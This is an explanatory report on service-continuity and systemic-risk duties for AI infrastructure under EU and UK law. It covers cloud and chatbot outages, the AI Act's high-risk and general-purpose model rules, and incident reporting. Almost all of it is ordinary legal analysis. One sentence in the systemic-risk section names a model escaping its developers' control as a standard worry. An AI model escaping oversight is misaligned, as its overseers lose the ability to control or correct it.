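# Service continuity and systemic-risk duties for AI infrastructure

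## How AI services stop, and what the law means by systemic risk

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, cloud services and hosted models on which AI applications run. Hospitals, banks and utilities increasingly rely on this infrastructure, which they mostly rent from other companies, and any part of it can stop working. Service continuity means keeping such a service available, or restoring it before the outage causes serious harm. Legislators have long imposed continuity duties on electricity suppliers and payment systems. The duties for AI infrastructure are newer and are spread across laws on product safety, cybersecurity and financial supervision. Those laws use some of the same terms in different senses, and "systemic risk" is the most confusing of them.

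UK finance has unusually detailed figures on its dependence on AI. They come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported on 26 October that 86% of firms use AI. Adoption is weak evidence of dependence, though, since a firm that uses AI only to tidy up meeting notes would lose little if the AI stopped working. The figures on suppliers are stronger evidence. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that 53% of the firms' most important AI systems come from outside suppliers. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, three suppliers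 account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. Only 24% of firms claimed to know their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances.

The percentages are rough because they come from self-reports by the roughly 100 regulated firms that completed the full questionnaire. The 79% is also a share of relationships, not firms, so it doesn't show how many banks would stop work if one of the three suppliers did.

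### The chain of supply

An AI service reaches its user through a chain of suppliers. A data centre supplies electricity, cooling and chips. A cloud provider turns these into computing, storage and networking that customers can rent by the hour. A model provider runs a trained model on machines it rents or owns, and sells access through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. An application company builds a product on the model, such as a tool that drafts discharge letters. The final user might be a nurse or a bank clerk, depending on the product. Under the EU's AI Act, the body that places a system or model on the market is its provider, and a body that uses a system in its work is a deployer, so a hospital that buys the letter-drafting tool is a deployer. Often the hospital's only contract is with the application company, and it may not know which cloud or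 data centre the product depends on.

The links are not always separate companies. SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok and also rents out a data centre to Anthropic, a competitor.

Each link can fail while the others are working. At the data centre, the weak point may be power. Fortune (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts about the swings in electricity demand caused by AI computing, and almost all described physical stress on the facilities. Cranks had broken off small gas engines that generate power on site, and one person reported cracks in the turbines at a SpaceXAI facility in Memphis, Tennessee.

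On 23 July 2026, a fault at a cloud infrastructure supplier disrupted ChatGPT and the API of its maker, OpenAI. The supplier was doing routine network maintenance when its maintenance system extended the work to extra devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of its regions (the geographical areas into which a cloud provider divides its data centres). Some users got errors from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic out of the affected region after about an hour, and the supplier had reversed the change by 11:26 a.m. The supplier's automatic defences against flooding attacks then switched on in other regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors.

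On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system inside OpenAI carried out a large batch of queued actions all at once, which cut the capacity available to several models for about 30 minutes. No outside supplier was involved. Applications can fail too, and Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, describes how Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November 2026, after a network change exposed a fault that had been dormant since an earlier upgrade. Users also lose the service when their own internet connection drops.

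These are all technical failures, meaning faults in hardware, software or networks, including mistakes during maintenance. Attackers can stop a service by disabling its systems or flooding them with traffic. A government order can stop a service that works, as with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A provider can also run out of money or retire a model that customers still use. The blog bayesiansapien (2026), relaying a notice from Grok's provider second-hand, reported two weeks' warning for the retirement of one version.

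For someone drafting a duty, the causes differ mainly in who can end the interruption. Engineers can repair a fault, usually within hours or a day, so a restoration deadline makes sense for faults. But they can't resolve an insolvency or lift an order. A duty consisting only of a restoration deadline would therefore cover the frequent interruptions but miss some of the longest.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

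Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a failure in its Northern Virginia region that lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes the failure in enough detail to follow it step by step.

DynamoDB is a database service that programs find through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS updates the directory entries automatically. One component, the Planner, produces successive plans for where traffic should go, and another, the Enactor, puts them into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, each in a different group of data centres, so that updates can continue if one is lost.

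That night one Enactor ran very late. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but the check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry. A second Enactor had meanwhile applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor's clean-up then deleted as obsolete. This emptied the directory entry for DynamoDB in the region and prevented any Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the system manually. The fault arose because two redundant Enactors, which AWS had built in for resilience, interfered with each other.

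Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the directory by 2:25. DynamoDB was back for all customers by 2:40, less than three hours after it went down, but most of the outage was still to come.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a kind of lease on every physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had lapsed by the time DynamoDB recovered. EC2 then tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and were all queued again. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. From 4:14 a.m., its engineers throttled incoming work and selectively restarted machines, and by 5:28 the leases were restored. New servers could start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks misidentified these half-connected servers as faulty and removed capacity from service until engineers turned off automatic removal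 at 9:36. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October for service to recover.

AWS published no count of the customers affected. InfoQ (2025) reported that the failure hit most services in the company's most popular region. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a law firm's briefing, mentions a cloud outage that month which affected many financial firms, though it does not name AWS. The clearest effects on the public were in Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres. Callers got busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in.

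The harm to each customer depended partly on its preparations. Servers that were already running kept running. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although they lagged behind the originals. But some customers could not log in to the management console in other regions, and for about an hour and a half Redshift users in every AWS region could not use one common type of credential, because Redshift looked up user groups through an identity service in Northern Virginia. Customers could not open a support case until 2:40 a.m. The support system had moved to another region as designed, but it then received invalid account data and locked legitimate users out.

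### The overlapping chatbot failures of 3 September 2026

Eleven months later, Claude (made by Anthropic), Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as relayed in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

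| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | about 10 a.m. | Outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) | about 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

The sources for the ChatGPT row disagree about how long the incident lasted. OpenAI said the routing error lasted 34 minutes and was fixed at 8:17, but its status page recorded errors after that. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a third-party copy of the status log, shows the incident open for 1 hour 57 minutes, which matches Engadget's closing time of 9:55. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15 instead.

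Of the three failures, Claude's and Grok's likely shared a cause, but the evidence is circumstantial and the connection is unproven. The two services began to fail within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in a directory of data centres, records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the whole capacity of that Memphis site, which houses SpaceXAI's chips. But Anthropic also runs on other suppliers' machines and has not named the infrastructure that failed, and SpaceXAI has not disclosed what went wrong in Memphis.

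The case is much weaker for ChatGPT. Its errors began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a separate cause. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Some users on X suggested a domino effect, in which people who couldn't use Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI has said nothing to support this, but such an effect would matter a lot to anyone who plans to use one chatbot as a backup for another. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

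Nobody has published the total number of people who lost access. In *Global AI Blackout*, Tiwari (2026) counted over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, but these figures include only people who reported a problem. Claude's failure also affected businesses that used its API and coding tool.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by the danger it poses. Article 5 prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements on safety, human oversight and robustness. They include safety components of regulated products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, among them credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as telling people that they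 are talking to a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The tiers overlap, since a hospital's high-risk system may run on a general-purpose model, and the maker of the system and the maker of the model then have different duties.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models deals with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) ties the term to these models' "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The standard worries all involve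 a working model, which might help someone make a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, or might escape its developers' control.

Financial regulators use "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk that one supplier's failure disrupts many organisations at once. UK law allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party, which places it under direct regulatory oversight, if its disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Morrison Foerster expects designations to depend on how much firms rely on the supplier, how important the services it supports are, whether substitutes exist, and how much harm a disruption would do. The product's capabilities are not among these factors, because the concern is that the product becomes unavailable.

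Suppose that one company sells two models. The first is among the most capable in the world, and the company offers it only to thirty security firms, which use it to look for software flaws. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers that ability, but the financial regulators' definition does not cover the model, because its sudden loss would only inconvenience those firms. The second model is small and old and turns speech into text, and four hundred hospitals use it to record what happens on their wards. It could not help anyone build a weapon, so it carries no systemic risk in the AI Act's sense. It does in the financial regulators' sense, because if it stopped one morning, the hospitals would be short of records by lunchtime.

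The distinction is not quite so clear in the Act's text. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk, includes reach, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users depending on a model therefore helps determine which models to watch, but the risk to be managed is still one that arises from capabilities.

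### Tolerable outage, substitutability and shared points of failure

Regulating dependence requires a way to measure it. One measure is tolerable outage, the longest interruption that a service's users can bear before serious harm follows. It depends on how the service is used, not on the technology. OpenAI's 30-minute fault in March would have briefly interrupted a marketing department's work, but a control room that relied on the same model to sort emergency calls might have exceeded its tolerable outage within the first five minutes.

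Suppliers usually promise instead that a service will be available for a certain percentage of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a service that was down once for 14.5 hours, as parts of AWS were, was still available for 99.8% of the year. A high percentage therefore does not protect a hospital from losing service for a whole day. It is also not obvious when an outage ends. On 3 September, the error OpenAI reported lasted 34 minutes, but the incident lasted nearly two hours. A week after the AWS outage, the call-centre service still had data to fill in. A legal time limit has to specify which of these moments counts as the end of the outage.

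Substitutability is how quickly and fully a customer can replace one supplier with another. Writing in ITPro after the September failures, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised companies to plan for several models and for fallback ways of working. The advice is sound, but the backup can fail too. That morning, a company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve had a working backup for about 80 minutes, from 6:23 to 7:43, before ChatGPT also became unreliable. Even a working backup may be a poor substitute. Another model will answer the same instructions differently, so a hospital that has tested its tool on one model cannot assume the results hold for another. A rival that can take on one new customer may also lack the capacity to take on all of the failed supplier's customers at once.

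A shared point of failure is a component whose failure stops several apparently separate services. Roda gives an example from outside AI. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted every departing flight in the country for over four hours after a router that a contractor was replacing flooded other routers in the air traffic control system with network traffic. The agency's backup communications ran on the same network. The identity service in Northern Virginia was a shared point of failure for Redshift users in other regions, and Memphis may have been one for Claude and Grok.

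Customers have difficulty finding shared points of failure. A bank that bought Claude and Grok to spread its risk would have had contracts with two competing companies, but those contracts would not necessarily have mentioned that one company rented a data centre from the other. Dai similarly complained that while providers leave the causes of the September failures unclear, customers cannot judge how concentrated their dependence is or how likely such failures are to recur.

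## Checking whether the AI Act's high-risk rules require continuity

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems mention backup plans but offer limited help to a utility that cannot find out which data centre its AI depends on. Much of the AI that keeps infrastructure running probably falls outside the high-risk category, and a provider can usually meet the requirements with a system that stops safely. Anyone applying the rules has to classify the system, work through the duties that follow, and then check whether a failure must be reported to the authorities.

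### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended for use as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying electricity, heating, gas or water. It does not list hospitals or banks. Unless the Commission uses its limited power to add uses to Annex III, a hospital's AI has to qualify as high-risk on some other ground, for example as a medical device or as a tool for sorting emergency calls. If it does qualify, most of the duties below also apply to it.

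The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the new Article 3(14), a component can qualify if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. A new paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

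The test of consequences is more useful for continuity, because an AI system that goes offline has failed in the ordinary sense of the word, and that failure endangers people if their safety depended on the system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this test can cover a system that seems at first to have nothing to do with safety.

Recital 55 of the Act supports the opposite reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A data centre can keep running with a broken fire alarm, so the alarm fits the description,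 but AI that assigns work to the servers does not, because the data centre cannot run without it. On this description, the more a service depends on an AI system to run, the weaker the case for calling that system a safety component.

The exclusion looks deliberate. During the negotiations, Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* reported that members of the European Parliament were working on a proposal to separate the management system from the safety component. A recital can explain a law, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The AI Act's provisions now include paragraph 1b.

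A better argument for the narrow view rests on the word "intended". Annex III requires that a system be intended for use as a safety component, and a provider that sells software to run a network can argue that it never intended to sell a safety device. But the definition makes a system a safety component if its failure endangers people. A provider that intends the system for a role in which its failure would endanger people therefore intends it for use as a safety component, however it markets the system. This is probably the better reading of the amended text, but no court has ruled on it.

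### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the narrow view. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the EU adopted the new definition. The consultation stayed open until 23 July, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a page on the Commission's help site for the Act. In September, another page on that site, *Critical Infrastructure*, still referred readers to draft guidelines. Even a final version would not settle the matter, because the Commission acknowledges in the chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

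For critical infrastructure, the European Commission's draft test is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against events that would injure people or damage property. The draft lists six functions that count, including detecting dangerous conditions and triggering a safe stop. AI that merely supports, informs, organises or optimises does not count. The Commission says a traffic-flow tool is not high-risk because its function "may affect the availability of services" but has no direct and immediate effect on physical integrity. So under the draft, loss of service alone is not enough. For critical digital infrastructure, the draft also excludes tools that predict network load or optimise a network. If AWS had used AI to do the work of the Planner and Enactors that failed in October 2025, that AI would probably have been outside the high-risk rules too.

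The draft narrows the category in two further ways. One is that, when deciding whether a system is a safety component, the Commission would consider whether a redundant system could prevent the physical harm. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it means that installing a backup can help take the main system outside the rules that encourage backups.

The other is a condition about the user. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. This condition is the Commission's own inference, because the directive defines critical infrastructure by whether an asset is necessary for an essential service and does not mention formal identification. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the same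 product can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another, and that a utility need not tell the provider whether it has been identified as a critical entity. It can instead ask for compliance in its procurement documents.

The draft's examples for the electricity supply come closest to the systems that a continuity duty would have to cover.

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
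|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drones that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protect the infrastructure |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's options |
| Warns the control centre of an impending outage | No | One precaution among several, and does not act by itself |
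| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle core safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. The last example is harder to defend, because the Commission accepts that forecast errors can affect grid stability and, through it, the electricity supply, yet considers the link to harm too indirect.

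The examples about roads are no more consistent. The Commission classifies as high-risk a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, and observes that managing the bridge does not require it. It excludes the traffic-flow tool partly because traffic systems can work without it. The Commission therefore treats the same fact as a reason for classification in one case and against it in the other. It also includes a traffic control system that communicates with road users, because a malfunction could cause gridlock, delay ambulances and make accidents more likely. This reasoning from consequences would apply equally well to many systems that run a power grid.

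A provider should therefore not treat the draft as a safe harbour, because its critical-infrastructure chapter gives little weight to the test of consequences, which the EU has since written into Article 6. Until the Commission reconciles the draft with Article 6, a provider whose system directly controls an essential service would be prudent to treat that system as high-risk. The exemptions in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, are unlikely to apply, since controlling a service involves much more than such tasks.

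### What the high-risk duties secure

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reducing them. The process should cover loss of service if that could hurt someone. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through adequate technical information. A provider whose product calls a model in a distant data centre must therefore consider what happens when the connection drops, and might install a smaller model on the customer's premises. Design cannot remove the risk of the provider's own insolvency or a government order. Article 9 can lead to better availability, but a provider may also comply by making the system stop safely and telling customers to keep their old equipment.

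Article 15(4) comes closest to a continuity duty. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. This covers a cloud failure, which is a fault in the environment. Robustness may be achieved through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

The "or" in that phrase lets a provider choose between a backup plan, which keeps the function going by other means, and a fail-safe plan, which recital 75 explains allows the system to interrupt its operation safely when something goes wrong. If the provider chooses a fail-safe plan, its customers can't use the system during the interruption. The article also sets no minimum availability and no time for restoring service. Technical standards could eventually set these figures, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline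 updated in October 2026, records only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

Whether the choice is really free depends on what the AI does. A robot arm that stops is usually safe. A system that controls the oxygen supply on a ward cannot stop safely unless something else takes over, so a provider that designed it to stop without a substitute would not have managed the risk. Articles 9 and 15(4) together therefore require functions of this kind to continue, but they do not require the AI itself to remain available.

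**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand it, override it, and use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. A person who can override an AI system may also be able to carry on without it during an outage. But the article covers supervising the AI while it runs, so a control room could have excellent overseers even if nobody there still knows how to do the work by hand.

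Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversight and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Suspension protects people from a dangerous system by making it unavailable. The article does not require the deployer to have a replacement ready, and it makes no express exception for cases where stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

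**Article 20** has a similar effect for providers. A provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. "As appropriate" allows the provider to repair a system while customers keep using it, so the article can sometimes help keep a system available. But if the provider disables the system, it must inform its deployers and need not give them advance notice or a substitute.

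Article 17 is one of two less prominent provisions that deal with supply more directly. It requires the provider's quality management system to cover resource management, "including security-of-supply related measures". The Act does not explain the phrase, but an authority could use it to ask what the provider would do if its cloud or model supplier failed. The provider would then need written procedures, though the article does not require them to achieve any particular result.

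Article 25(4) requires a provider to have a written agreement with any supplier whose model, tools or services it builds into a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. The agreement could give the provider early warning of maintenance, or help with moving to another data centre, if the provider needs these to meet Article 15, but the supplier does not have to promise that its model will keep running.

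### When someone must report an outage

Reporting does not restore a service, but it would at least tell the authorities which systems fail and why. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to any one of four outcomes:

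- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives them as 15 days in general, 10 if the incident may have caused a death, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately.

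The two-day limit is short, but few outages are likely to trigger it, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Act does not define "irreversible", and DLA Piper (2025) noted that the industry had criticised the definition's undefined and vague terms. The word more naturally refers to a disruption that operators cannot undo by restoring the service, such as the destruction of equipment or the permanent loss of the records needed to run a network. If lost hours alone made an outage irreversible, the word would exclude nothing. On the narrower reading, a failure as long as the AWS outage would not count if everything worked again the next day.

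A reversible outage might still be reportable because of the harm it caused. If someone died because an AI system had stopped, the first outcome would apply even if the service later recovered. This gives odd results for anyone monitoring dependence. A day-long failure at forty water companies would go unreported if everyone coped, but a much shorter failure at one company would require a report if it injured someone.

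Article 73(9) further narrows the incidents that must be reported. If providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 applies this to critical infrastructure under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, according to Latham & Watkins. Because the exception depends on the provider's existing duties, it could cover a grid operator that built its own AI but might not cover an outside software company that sold the same system. The guidance does not address the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

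### The amended dates

None of the high-risk requirements discussed here applies yet. The European Union moved the date for Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. This group includes most AI in medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to the lack of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

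The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 9 to 27. Article 73 is in another chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them does not apply until the new dates. Article 73 therefore probably has no practical effect on infrastructure AI before then.

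Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged product after December 2027. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

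The exemption may not last for AI that relies on a hosted model. If the model's maker retires the version in use, the system's provider has to switch to another. A regulator could regard that switch as a significant change of design, which might bring the whole system under the Act.

Once the rules apply, national authorities will supervise infrastructure AI even if one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The amendments make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most such systems, but not of those under point 2 of Annex III.

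### A grid with two AI systems

Suppose a government has identified a regional electricity operator as a critical entity. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, so the operator uses one AI system, the balancer, to send instructions to power stations and batteries every few seconds. A second system, the protector, detects dangerous overloads and disconnects lines before equipment burns. Both depend on models in the same cloud region.

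The protector is high-risk under any interpretation. Its purpose is to prevent physical harm, the grid could carry electricity without it, and the Commission's draft explicitly includes AI that triggers a safe stop.

The balancer is the difficult case. It should be high-risk on the wording of the amended Act, but an authority that followed the Commission's draft might decide otherwise. Recital 55 weighs against classification because the grid needs the balancer to function, and the draft excludes optimisation. An authority might add that if the balancer failed, the protector would prevent physical damage and the only result would be a blackout. But a blackout endangers people who use ventilators at home, and Article 6(1b) refers to health and safety without requiring damage to the grid. The Commission's reason for excluding imbalance forecasts is also weak here, because the balancer acts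 on the grid directly.

If the cloud region fails on a winter evening, the protector loses access to its model. Its provider has chosen a fail-safe plan, so the system disconnects the lines it can no longer monitor, and thousands of homes lose power. The provider may well have complied with Article 15(4). It could have avoided the blackout by running a copy of the model at the substation, but the article does not clearly require that.

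The balancer has no equivalent way to stop safely, because the grid needs balancing even when the AI is unavailable. If the balancer is high-risk, its provider must have planned for simpler software or human dispatchers to take over. Otherwise, the high-risk rules require no plan, although more homes may depend on the balancer than on the protector.

Power returns after fourteen hours. If nobody has suffered serious harm and no property has been badly damaged, the outage probably requires no report under Article 73, because the operator has reversed it. If the overload destroyed a transformer that will take months to replace, the disruption was arguably irreversible and the two-day reporting limit applies. A death at home would instead have to be reported within ten days if the failure of a high-risk system led to it directly or indirectly. If the balancer alone caused the death and the authority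 has classified the balancer as outside the high-risk rules, its provider does not have to report the death under Article 73.

Whether the backup and reporting rules for high-risk AI apply depends partly on the installation date. If the operator is a private company that puts both systems into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes their design, neither set of rules will apply.

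## Checking whether the rules for general-purpose models cover outages

Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties from the utilities or software firms that build on those models. Unlike the high-risk requirements, these duties already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For ordinary general-purpose models, they cover transparency and copyright, not availability. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, but even these probably don't require them to prevent outages or assure customers that the model will be available.

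### How the Act classifies a model

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a page on the Commission's help site, sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk category. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if the model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a threshold that the July 2026 amendments left unchanged. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of such models. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

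Article 52 allows a provider to contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification under Article 51, since a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose a systemic risk.

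Training compute is a very weak indicator of how much society depends on a model. Hacker and colleagues warn that the compute threshold could miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure while catching large models that society hardly uses. The criteria in Annex XIII are broader. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) associates criteria (a) to (e) with capability and the last two with reach.

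| Annex XIII criterion | Measures |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model | Capability |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Capability |
| (c) Computation used for training | Capability |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text | Capability |
| (e) Test results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
| (f) Impact on the internal market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
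| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

Under criterion (f), a model with 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but this does not automatically place it in the category. The Commission must still weigh that impact with the other criteria, in what the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls an "overall assessment".

Reach is also a poor measure of dependence. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They acknowledge that a model may also pose systemic risk because of where customers use it, for example in infrastructure, healthcare or finance, but leave that outside their study. They warn that counting API customers understates reach, because one customer may serve many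 people. A company that sells a letter-drafting tool to four hundred hospitals might count as a single business user of the underlying model. A model used by ten thousand marketing agencies would meet the presumption, even if all of them could manage without it for a day.

None of the seven criteria measures how long an outage users could tolerate or how easily they could replace the model, although financial regulators consider substitutes when they designate critical suppliers. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model that only turns speech into text probably does not qualify, so the Commission could not designate it even if every hospital in the EU relied on it.

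### Whether an outage can be a systemic risk

Classification determines which providers have the heavier duties. Whether those duties cover outages depends mainly on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread along the value chain. The effect on the market may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

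A large outage easily satisfies the requirements on market impact and spread. An outage that stops work at banks and factories damages the "Union market" even on a purely economic reading, which Hacker and colleagues worry would exclude harms such as discrimination. Its effects also spread along the value chain, from the model to applications and then to users such as hospitals.

The word "specific" makes it difficult to apply these rules to outages, because any hosted service can go down, including payroll software that contains no AI. Model capabilities played no part in the AWS outage of October 2025.

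The best-known argument that the rules do cover outages comes from *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, which lists "disruptions of critical sectors" among the effects of systemic risk. It adds that this risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and is influenced by its reliability. That description would seem to fit a hospital whose records tool has stopped working. But a recital cannot widen the definition of systemic risk, and this one also makes sense if outages are excluded. A model that helped an attacker shut down a power grid would disrupt a critical sector while working perfectly, and "reliability" may refer to whether a model's answers are correct.

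A stronger argument relies on Article 51, which allows the European Commission to designate a model because its impact, rather than its capabilities, is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The Commission also describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Suppose it designated a less capable model because of its reach. If systemic risks could arise only from high-impact capabilities, that model would pose none, and the designation would be pointless because the provider would have nothing to assess or mitigate. One could avoid this result by reading the definition broadly enough to include harms that come from reach.

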